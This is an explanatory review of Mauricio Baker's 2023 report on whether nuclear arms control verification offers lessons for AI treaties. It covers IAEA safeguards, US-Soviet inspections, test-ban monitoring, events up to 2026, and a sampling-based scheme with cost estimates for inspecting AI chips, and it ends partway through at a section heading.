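# Mauricio Baker's 2023 Report on Nuclear Arms Control Verification and AI Treaties

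## What is the report, and what does it argue?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are following its rules. Any international limit on artificial intelligence would probably need it, because a limit that only one side follows can leave that side worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes precautions when its rivals do not weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from its rivals' systems. A government that cannot tell what its rivals are doing therefore has a reason not to limit its own AI development.

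To convince a rival that it is complying, a state has to reveal information, and in AI the information worth checking is also worth stealing: training data, algorithms, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who copies them can use to run the model). Arms control had this problem before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure others, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security, and that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Governments have not resolved this problem for AI. As recently as 24 November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could verify.

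Mauricio Baker wrote *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) alone, two years before the paper with Kulp. In it, Baker examines whether states could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI, using nuclear arms control as the test case. Nuclear arms control is a good test case because it has more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Baker counts only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War with such requirements, one on chemical weapons and one, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe. Other researchers had already compared AI with nuclear weapons, but Baker found no earlier comparison that covered verification in detail.

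Baker posted the report on the preprint server arXiv on 8 April 2023, listing Stanford University as an affiliation, and did the research primarily as an independent contractor with OpenAI's Policy Research Team. Jade Leung helped choose the research question and commented on drafts. Baker thanks OpenAI for its support but notes that the report does not necessarily reflect the company's views. The disclaimer matters because OpenAI is one of the developers that a treaty of this kind would bind. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Mauricio Baker*, Baker is a doctoral researcher at Oxford and a fellow at RAND, an American research institute, and works on how countries could oversee AI hardware.

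The nuclear evidence comes from three kinds of treaty. In nonproliferation treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited the missiles, bombers or warheads that each kept ready for use, and monitored each other by satellite and, under the later treaties, through on-site inspections. In test bans, states gave up some or all nuclear test explosions, which seismic and other sensors can detect from far away. Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of treaty, though weaker earlier systems did fail.

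### Why verification might rest on chips

Nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium. Weapons-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to acquire, and it is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. The nearest counterpart for AI is the AI chip, a high-end processor specialized for training and running AI models.

At the time of Baker's report, developers needed hundreds or thousands of these chips, running for weeks or months, to train a large model. By early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. That many chips take up a data center and draw a lot of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can measure compute (the computing power that goes into AI) and deny it to particular users, and that a handful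 of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

Chips are fairly clearly the easiest ingredient of AI to track, at least for the largest models. Data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and people can share them without giving them up. Electricity leaves a larger trace, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would mean intruding on activities unrelated to AI.

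Inspectors who know where the chips are still need trustworthy evidence of how each one was used. The same hardware can train a model for medical research or one for criminal misuse, and at most the code and data differ. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

For that, Baker relies on a proposal that Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, was developing at the same time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposes that the low-level software on each chip save, at random moments, a copy of whatever part of a model's weights the chip is holding, along with a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips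 at random, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints, and ask for the transcript that explains each one. To test whether a transcript is genuine, the two sides would rerun short stretches of the training on a small set of computers that both trust and that have no outside connection, so that the inspectors never see the raw data. Governments would track chips from the factory onward and keep a directory of owners, to stop anyone from building up a secret stock. One incriminating chip is enough to expose a large run, so inspectors could leave most chips alone. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide and still have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end. Shavit acknowledges open problems with the design. Nobody has a proven way to detect a forged transcript when the forger has a government's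 resources, and chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit works on how chips could supply the evidence and Baker on whether states would tolerate its collection, and each thanks the other.

### What the rules would cover

Baker gives two example rules, without saying whether either is wise. One would require the developer of a large model to stop training it if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. Counting chips would be only the first step in verifying such a rule. An inspector would also need confidence that the model being tested was the one trained on those chips, and that no second model was being trained elsewhere.

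Baker considers only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. This excludes small models, including some with military uses, and much of what happens after training. As Shavit points out, once the weights of a dangerous model exist, people can copy them without being detected and run them on consumer hardware.

Baker also considers only verification. The report leaves out other obstacles that could sink negotiations, such as international tensions, a lack of political will, or a misreading of the other side's red lines. It also leaves out whether a treaty's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, even if states could verify it perfectly. Baker focuses on verification because weak verification does less to deter cheating, makes it less likely that anyone will stop a violation in time, and gives states that would rather comply a motive to cheat first in case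 others already have.

### The argument

Baker begins with the objections that governments raised when they negotiated nuclear verification, and assumes that an AI treaty would face similar ones. Baker identifies eleven pressures in the negotiating records and treaties, ranging from the protection of commercial secrets to the wishes of particular senators. Six of them get less weight, because they look less serious for AI or because the preparations discussed below would deal with them. Privacy rights, for example, matter less if inspectors visit data centers and stay out of people's homes. Baker groups the remaining five into three obstacles: secrecy and security, direct cost, and the absence of legal authority and precedent.

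For each obstacle, Baker asks whether preparation could make it "manageable", meaning that some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, and that states adopted that system and it succeeded. This test is fairly generous, because one precedent is enough and each obstacle can have a different one. Passing it therefore doesn't show that states have ever accepted all these difficulties at once, or that they would accept the same costs for AI as they did for nuclear weapons. Baker concedes that states will probably accept less costly verification for AI, because AI security is a lower priority for them, although that could change as the risks become more pressing.

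States would have to give up some secrecy by disclosing where their data centers are, but they have made similar disclosures before. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Chip inspections and built-in monitoring features are more troubling, since either could give spies or saboteurs a way to reach models and data. Baker's answer depends on methods that let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing secrets or creating new security vulnerabilities. Even then, officials might dislike having foreign inspectors near the machines, but this also has a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors have counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the technical details.

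The costs of verification include building monitoring features into chips, inspecting the chips, and lost computing time, since the features may slow the chips down. Baker estimates very roughly that inspections would cost states about as much as the nonproliferation inspections they already accept, or less, provided that consumer chips do not offer a way around the rules. The claim about manufacturing and lost computing time is weaker and depends heavily on research, which together with a limited set of rules "could theoretically" keep the total cost within what states accepted in the nuclear case.

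The legal obstacle is that governments have no established practice of inspecting each other's AI chips and no treaty that authorizes it. Baker proposes starting small. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all the nuclear facilities that a state declared, and began searching for secret ones in many countries only in the 1990s. Washington and Moscow likewise allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles they depended on more. He thinks the first arrangement can be modest as long as its legal powers are flexible. When the IAEA strengthened its system in the 1990s, it could adopt some changes by majority vote, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

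The report's conclusion depends on two preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders". Researchers would have to develop ways of checking hardware that are private, secure and affordable. Governments would have to set up an initial verification system that, though incomplete, could be strengthened quickly if the political will appeared. If both preparations were made, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale training would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control has managed before; otherwise, states would face worse problems. Baker describes this outlook as "qualified optimism".

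The nuclear record supports the second preparation more than the first, because states have gradually strengthened verification several times. Private and secure checking of AI hardware is still a research goal, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious equivalent to verifying what software a chip has run. Baker also anticipates the objection that a study of nuclear politics will miss technical problems specific to AI, and replies that those problems are mostly about making verification private and efficient, which the first preparation already covers. That reply is consistent, but it means the nuclear precedents bear on whether states would accept a working method of inspecting chips, not on whether engineers can produce one.

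## What does the history of nuclear verification show?

Most nuclear verification begins with a self-report. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons tells the IAEA where it keeps nuclear material and how much is at each site, and inspectors check the report. Such reports are useful even when a government lies. Baker points out that a site-by-site list forces a dishonest state to tell a much more detailed lie, which a visit to a single site might expose. The details can also contradict each other. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

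### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear facility operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. How closely they measure depends on the kind of diversion they are looking for. Quick, rough measurements of many containers will reveal if someone has taken a lot of material from a few of them. These measurements will miss a little taken from each of many containers, so inspectors apply more sensitive methods to a random sample.

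Random sampling lets inspectors detect missing material without checking every container. If one container in ten is missing material, 22 containers picked at random from a large stock have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Doubling the sample to 44 raises that chance only to 99 percent. Because of these diminishing returns, the IAEA settles for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. It aims to catch diversions large enough for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics argue that a state could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of those amounts.

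The IAEA carries out routine inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. It chooses the interval so that it would notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, although critics say modern enrichment is too fast for this schedule. Between visits, tamper-indicating seals and video cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material. Inspectors also compare each facility with its design, during construction and afterward, to make sure the layout doesn't make cheating easy. Baker finds no case in about fifty years of these agreements of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under safeguards.

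### Secret facilities and the Iraqi program

States that wanted nuclear weapons mostly worked in places inspectors did not visit. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, the standard IAEA agreement since the early 1970s, and the safeguards did not alert the agency. The agreement's negotiators had concentrated on declared facilities.

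Baker collects four explanations for this gap from nuclear experts, who mostly offer little evidence for them. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities. They also thought that most states could not master every step of making nuclear fuel on their own, that governments would refuse to give inspectors far-reaching access, and that the IAEA had no good method of finding hidden sites anyway. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the others held only for a while. The agreement allowed "special inspections" at undeclared places, but governments considered them appropriate only when the IAEA already had credible evidence of a violation, which made them nearly useless for finding such evidence.

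Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons under this system. Its secret program operated in buildings next to the declared facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting. Outsiders discovered it in 1991 only because a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the First Gulf War and the UN Security Council then gave the IAEA far more authority in Iraq than it normally has. After its invasion of Kuwait provoked an international backlash, Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards. It dropped the plan after coalition bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, so the plan never tested the safeguards on declared material.

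Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards." The agency first looked for powers it already had but was not using. It began asking for design information earlier and introduced environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Other changes needed new legal authority, so the IAEA and its members negotiated the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report on more places, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors may visit those places at 24 hours' notice and take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a state that cannot provide access may offer an alternative. More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, but many others have not.

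Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA has no systematic way to search a country. Someone has to suggest where to look, and Baker concludes that this is usually a national intelligence agency. The IAEA has investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four states, and its ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. It acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had special postwar powers in Iraq. Inspectors still matter, because other governments can dismiss a rival's intelligence as disinformation more easily than they can dismiss samples from an international agency. But governments don't have to share tips, and the Iraqi case shows that a secret program can go undetected without them.

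### Missiles, bombers and warheads

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage, so the two sides relied on national technical means, mainly satellites. It helped that neither side was allowed to jam the other's satellites or put nets over its own mobile missiles.

On-site inspections began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and continued under START I (1991) and New START (2010), which limited long-range weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were and updated the list as they moved. Each could then carry out a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty. Inspectors mostly counted and measured things, sometimes with tape measures. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 monitors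 lived nearby and watched the fence and gates, without ever going inside, to make sure no banned missile left. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little. None of the three treaties sent inspectors to look for secret bases, so countries continued to rely on satellites and spies to find them.

Only one allegation of serious secret cheating arose under these three treaties. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The accusation came about five years after development began, but Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing, and the missile may not have been recognizable as a violation until late in the tests. Five years after the accusation, US officials said that Russia had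 deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty. This evidence comes largely from the government that made the accusation, so it is weaker than an independent finding. Detection did not make Russia give up the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty.

### Nuclear tests

Test bans rely on distant sensors instead of self-reports. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its organization, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensor stations. By February 2026, it had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others collect radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion from the waves it produces, much as they would an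 earthquake, and can trace particles back to a rough origin by running a model of the world's winds in reverse.

The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. These were fairly easy cases, since North Korea announced the tests and did not try to hide them. The main suspected violation of an earlier test ban is the Vela incident, a possible explosion in 1979, before the present network existed. The evidence about it is mixed.

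### Few attempts to cheat

Baker correctly finds that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but that record rests on few attempts to cheat. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons with an Additional Protocol in operation. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. That counts as a detection, though nobody outside Iran knows how long the activity had gone on before inspectors found it. In arms limitation, neither Washington nor Moscow is widely believed to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

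The small number of known violations may mean that verification deterred cheating, or that the states involved had little wish to cheat. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and it would omit any program that stayed secret. Baker replies that states usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, and that later governments often expose what earlier ones hid. The IAEA is also slower to reach conclusions than the clean record might suggest. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

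Detection has also failed to prevent proliferation. Early inspections found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Despite years of diplomacy that followed, North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### What made intrusion acceptable

Governments accepted foreign inspectors only with many precautions against spying. Under START I, for example, the host's officials escorted inspectors throughout a visit, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. When the host supplied the equipment, inspectors could test it for tampering. IAEA cameras recorded sensitive facilities without transmitting live pictures. The soft covers over warheads in New START inspections were another precaution. The IAEA reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a leak of its confidential safeguards information since 1970. This is the agency's own claim, but states continued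 to admit its inspectors.

Advance notice of inspections was another compromise, since it gives the host time to arrange escorts and access but also gives a cheater time to hide evidence. Inspections of declared facilities originally required 24 hours' notice, which the Additional Protocol cut to two. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. START I made a more drastic concession to military fears. It let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, so inspectors could lose access when the two sides trusted each other least.

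Inspections also became more intrusive as governments got used to them. The IAEA now uses unannounced inspections, which governments would have regarded as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty" when it began inspecting research reactors, according to one of the agency's own histories. The Soviet Union likewise accepted missile inspections fifteen years after its refusal in 1972. Experience seems to have helped, and some historians consider the gradual approach critical to the IAEA's present system. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the agency's largest expansion came only after the shock of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

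### New START, Iran and alleged tests since 2025

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Washington and Moscow without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The two countries had suspended inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. Moscow then offered to keep the main limits after the treaty's expiry, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have started (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The treaty ended without a replacement because the two governments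 could not agree on one, so its expiry is not evidence against the methods they had used to count each other's missiles.

Iran is a more dangerous case of the same problem. It has not let the IAEA back into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Nuclear facilities were also attacked in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency's estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. By September 2026 the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared one day before the June 2025 war, and they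 have not confirmed its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). In a confidential report in November, the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026), and Grossi says that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Whoever is right, the IAEA has acknowledged that it has lost track of the material, so safeguards did not overlook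 a diversion. But without access the agency can't rule out a diversion now, and a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason not to reveal what survived the last ones.

The closest case to a failure of detection is a possible Chinese nuclear test. On 6 February 2026, a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls it the first direct US accusation that China had violated the test ban. DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle its shock waves. In rock like that at China's test site, decoupling might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would resemble one of 10 to 20 tons. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for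 the United States to resume its own testing. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, President Trump has also accused Russia of secret tests, and Moscow denies it.

According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the CTBTO first responded that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Eleven days later it added that they had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, but these events were too far below that level for the CTBTO to determine their cause with confidence. According to Liang, the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*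 found nothing conclusive in satellite images.

If China did carry out the test, the strongest test ban system recorded a violation but did not identify it as one. The test would have had limited military value for China, though tests of a few hundred tons can help designers improve a weapon. Better sensors might make such tests easier to identify. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

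Lack of consent is also part of this problem. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more states to ratify it, including China and the United States. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that very small tests at former test sites might go undetected in the meantime. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an on-site inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

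## How would AI chips be counted and inspected, and what would it cost?

Before inspectors can check what a developer did with an AI chip, they need to know that the chip exists and where it is. An appendix to Baker's report sketches a method of chip accounting, in which inspectors would keep and check a record of how many AI chips there are, where they are and whether anyone has tampered with them. Baker offers the sketch as a proof of feasibility, not a policy suggestion. Most of its methods come from nuclear verification, because governments have already shown they will accept those.

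A state that joined this hypothetical agreement would have to give its cutting-edge AI chips certain design features, including a unique identifier. It would also have to tell an international organization where those chips and the machines that make them are located. Chips of data-center quality would have to stay in factories, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, except for limited periods in transit. This would limit the number of places to inspect. Baker leaves open which chips and data centers the agreement would cover, and how people could keep buying powerful consumer chips without creating a loophole.

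Inspectors would look only for large violations, in which many chips are at undeclared places or lack the required features. A few dozen chips are not enough to train a large model, so losing track of them would be less worrying than losing track of a few kilograms of plutonium.

### From the factory to destruction

A government that wanted secret chips could under-report what its declared machines produce. To catch this, instruments on the machines or their power supply would measure production. Inspectors would check whether the factory had bought more materials than its reported output needs, and monitors at the gates would look for unreported shipments, as American and Soviet monitors did at missile plants. If the government hid an extra machine in a declared factory, inspectors could search for it, compare the building with its declared design and trace machine purchases. They would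 have fewer ways to detect a factory built entirely in secret. For that case, Baker relies on satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites already under suspicion.

Sales records are more useful when there are few suppliers. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the chips' smallest features. China's Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, and its chips were about 6 percent of the total in 2025. Monitoring TSMC alone would therefore miss part of China's supply, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

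Cameras would monitor chips in transit from the factory, and the vehicles carrying them would have GPS devices. Inspections at the destination could reveal whether any chips had disappeared on the way. Cameras would also cover the data centers and storage sites where the chips are kept most of the time.

At the end of the chips' life, a government could claim to have melted down chips that it had kept. Inspectors or unattended cameras would watch the destruction. Alternatively, the treaty could require a long storage period first, so that the chips would be obsolete before anyone could divert them. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, so storage might have to last years. Even then, an old chip could help train a less advanced but dangerous model.

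### Inspections at a data center

Baker distinguishes three inspections at data centers, though inspectors could combine some of them in one visit. To check for diversion, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the operator's own list, and the operator has to produce those chips. An operator who had secretly moved a chip might claim to have just shipped it legitimately, so Baker suggests requiring each site to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Shavit notes that manufacturers often already burn a serial number into a chip, which inspectors can read both physically and electronically.

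To find undeclared chips, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and check the identifiers of a selection against the list. They also use detection equipment to search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and compare the building with its declared design to find hidden rooms. Other inspectors watch the exits, because staff might carry chips from room to room ahead of the search.

The inspection for tampering is the most technical. Inspectors choose chips at random and check whether anyone has altered the features that record how the chips are used. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. An operator who doesn't want foreigners in the building could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. This inspection works only if the chips already have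 trustworthy security features, which the accounting system cannot supply.

### Five layers and three layers

Baker claims at least five layers of defense against secret stocks of chips. The scheme has at least two measures that might detect any way of getting chips to an undeclared site, and at least two more that might detect any way of keeping and using them there. Human sources, meaning interviews and tips, are the fifth layer. For example, if a government moved chips from a declared data center to a hidden one, cameras or an inspection for diversion might reveal the loss. Satellites or the tracking of data-center equipment purchases might reveal the new site, and an employee might report the move. Inspections, cameras and human sources provide three layers of defense against tampering at declared sites.

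Baker thinks a few of these layers could each give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, while the rest only "appear to have a significant chance" of working. One of the stronger layers combines instruments on chip-making machines, the search for undeclared machines, inspections for diversion and the waiting period before destruction.

The five layers could also fail together, so they offer less protection than five independent layers would. Cameras, gate monitors and inspections all need the host government's cooperation, and a government that expels inspectors removes several layers at once. Challenge inspections need a tip from another source, which in the nuclear case has usually been an intelligence agency. Still, a cheater would have to avoid detection at several stages, and a violation at a declared site would be traceable to a particular facility, owner and state.

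### How many chips to examine

As with nuclear material, inspectors could rely on a random sample. If N chips exist and a serious violation needs M of them, a chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − M/N of not being one of the M. The probability that *n* independent picks all miss is (1 − M/N)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to the acceptable chance of failure, 1 − p, and solving for *n* gives Baker's formula for the number of chips to examine each year:

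**n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)**

Here p is the desired probability of detection and F is the number of inspection rounds per year. The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice, which makes the answer slightly too high.

Baker sets p at 0.9, F at 1 and N at 2.5 billion, a deliberately large number of chips. With these values, inspectors must examine about 58,000 chips annually if a violation needs 100,000 chips for a year, or about 580,000 if it needs only 10,000.

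Because M is tiny compared with N, the formula reduces almost exactly to n = 2.3 × F × N/M at 90 percent confidence. The share of chips to examine is therefore 2.3 × F/M, which does not depend on how many chips exist worldwide. With one round a year, inspectors need to examine 0.0023 percent of all chips when M is 100,000 and 0.023 percent when M is 10,000.

The current stock is much smaller than Baker's example. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind that figure, leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two between the low and high ends. With 20 million chips, the calculation gives:

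| Chips needed for a violation (M) | Examined per year if N = 2.5 billion | Examined per year if N = 20 million | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 460 | 0.0023% |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 4,600 | 0.023% |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 46,000 | 0.23% |

The stock of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though part of that growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. Even if the number of chips has doubled to 40 million, inspectors would need to examine only about 920 or 9,200 of them for Baker's two values of M.

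The table includes the last row because Baker's choice of M is open to question. Baker cites Google's PaLM model, which was trained on 6,000 chips for two months, equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year. Detecting a training run of that size would take ten times as many examinations as Baker's more demanding case.

Setting F at 1 is also lenient, because a year is a long time to wait for evidence of a violation. A 90 percent chance of detection every month would take twelve times as many examinations. With an M of 10,000, that means examining about 55,000 chips a year for the current stock, which still seems practical, and 6.9 million a year for a stock of 2.5 billion.

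Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors for 10 million chips, half the current number, shows how much these two choices matter. It is based on about 232,000 samples a year, calculated with nearly the same formula but adjusted for chips that happen not to have saved a record of the run. The number of samples is high because Shavit requires detection within a month, and a month-long run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs only about 1,300 chips at the speed Shavit assumes. For a run about thirteen times larger, on chips a third as fast, the figure falls to about 6,000 samples a year.

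### Comparing the cost with nuclear inspections

Baker compares the scheme with the IAEA's work by number of inspections, number of items examined and output lost while facilities stand idle, but gives no budget for the scheme. Baker counts a figure as "roughly similar" if it is less than ten times the IAEA's, and warns that all these figures are very rough.

Baker says the IAEA conducted about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, using a broad count. Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, reports 2,179 inspections for 2019, and the IAEA's usual figure of about 3,000 also includes checks of facility designs and visits under the Additional Protocol. When Baker was writing, estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer would have held cutting-edge AI chips. Even with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit each one nearly three times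 a year without exceeding 2,900 visits. Baker suggests that if data centers multiplied, governments could limit how many they authorized to hold such chips.

Baker assumes that the IAEA takes a full inventory at 80 percent of 700 facilities and examines 250 items at each, or 140,000 items a year. The IAEA also checks about 25,000 seals. Inspectors would examine 580,000 chips in Baker's more demanding case, about four times the inventory figure, and 4,600 chips for the current stock, about 3 percent of it. With monthly detection and 2.5 billion chips, however, the burden would be about 49 times the IAEA's, well outside Baker's margin.

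Baker compares these numbers with the size of the world economy, assuming that a richer world can afford more inspections. At a low price of $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world spends on research and development. Baker argues that the stock could hardly grow much beyond that unless the economy grew too.

The number of items is a poor measure of the labor involved, though, because checking a seal may take much less work than establishing that a hostile government has not modified a chip. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 580,000 chips would require 580 inspectors, about twice the 275 or so that the IAEA has. The current stock would require about five, plus the people who search buildings, watch exits and monitor factories.

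Baker estimates how much output inspections would cost, starting with nuclear power, whose sales make up 0.4 percent of the world's annual economic output. He assumes that inspections stop the average nuclear facility for two days a year. The loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output. For AI, he assumes that a violation needs 10,000 chips, so inspectors examine 0.023 percent of the stock, and that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. He also assumes that AI chips produce all of the world's output. The loss is then 0.023 percent × 100/365, or about 0.006 percent, three times the nuclear figure.

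Treating chips as the whole economy makes the estimate much too high. If they produced 5 percent of world output, the loss would be about 0.0003 percent. But the assumption that each examination idles 100 chips could be too low, because chips in a training run work in sync and removing one server might delay many others. If each examination stopped 10,000 chips for a day, the loss would be 0.6 percent in Baker's extreme case, where chips are the whole economy, and 0.03 percent if they produced 5 percent of output. Operators could avoid much of this loss by keeping spare servers or scheduling inspections between runs, although scheduled inspections are easier to prepare for. Baker also assumes that inspectors can measure a factory's output without stopping its machines, and says costs could be much higher if they can't.

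Baker's conclusion about inspection costs holds up well for the current number of chips and for violations that need at least 10,000 of them. It does not include the cost of designing new chips or the computing time their monitoring features use.

### Better algorithms make violations smaller

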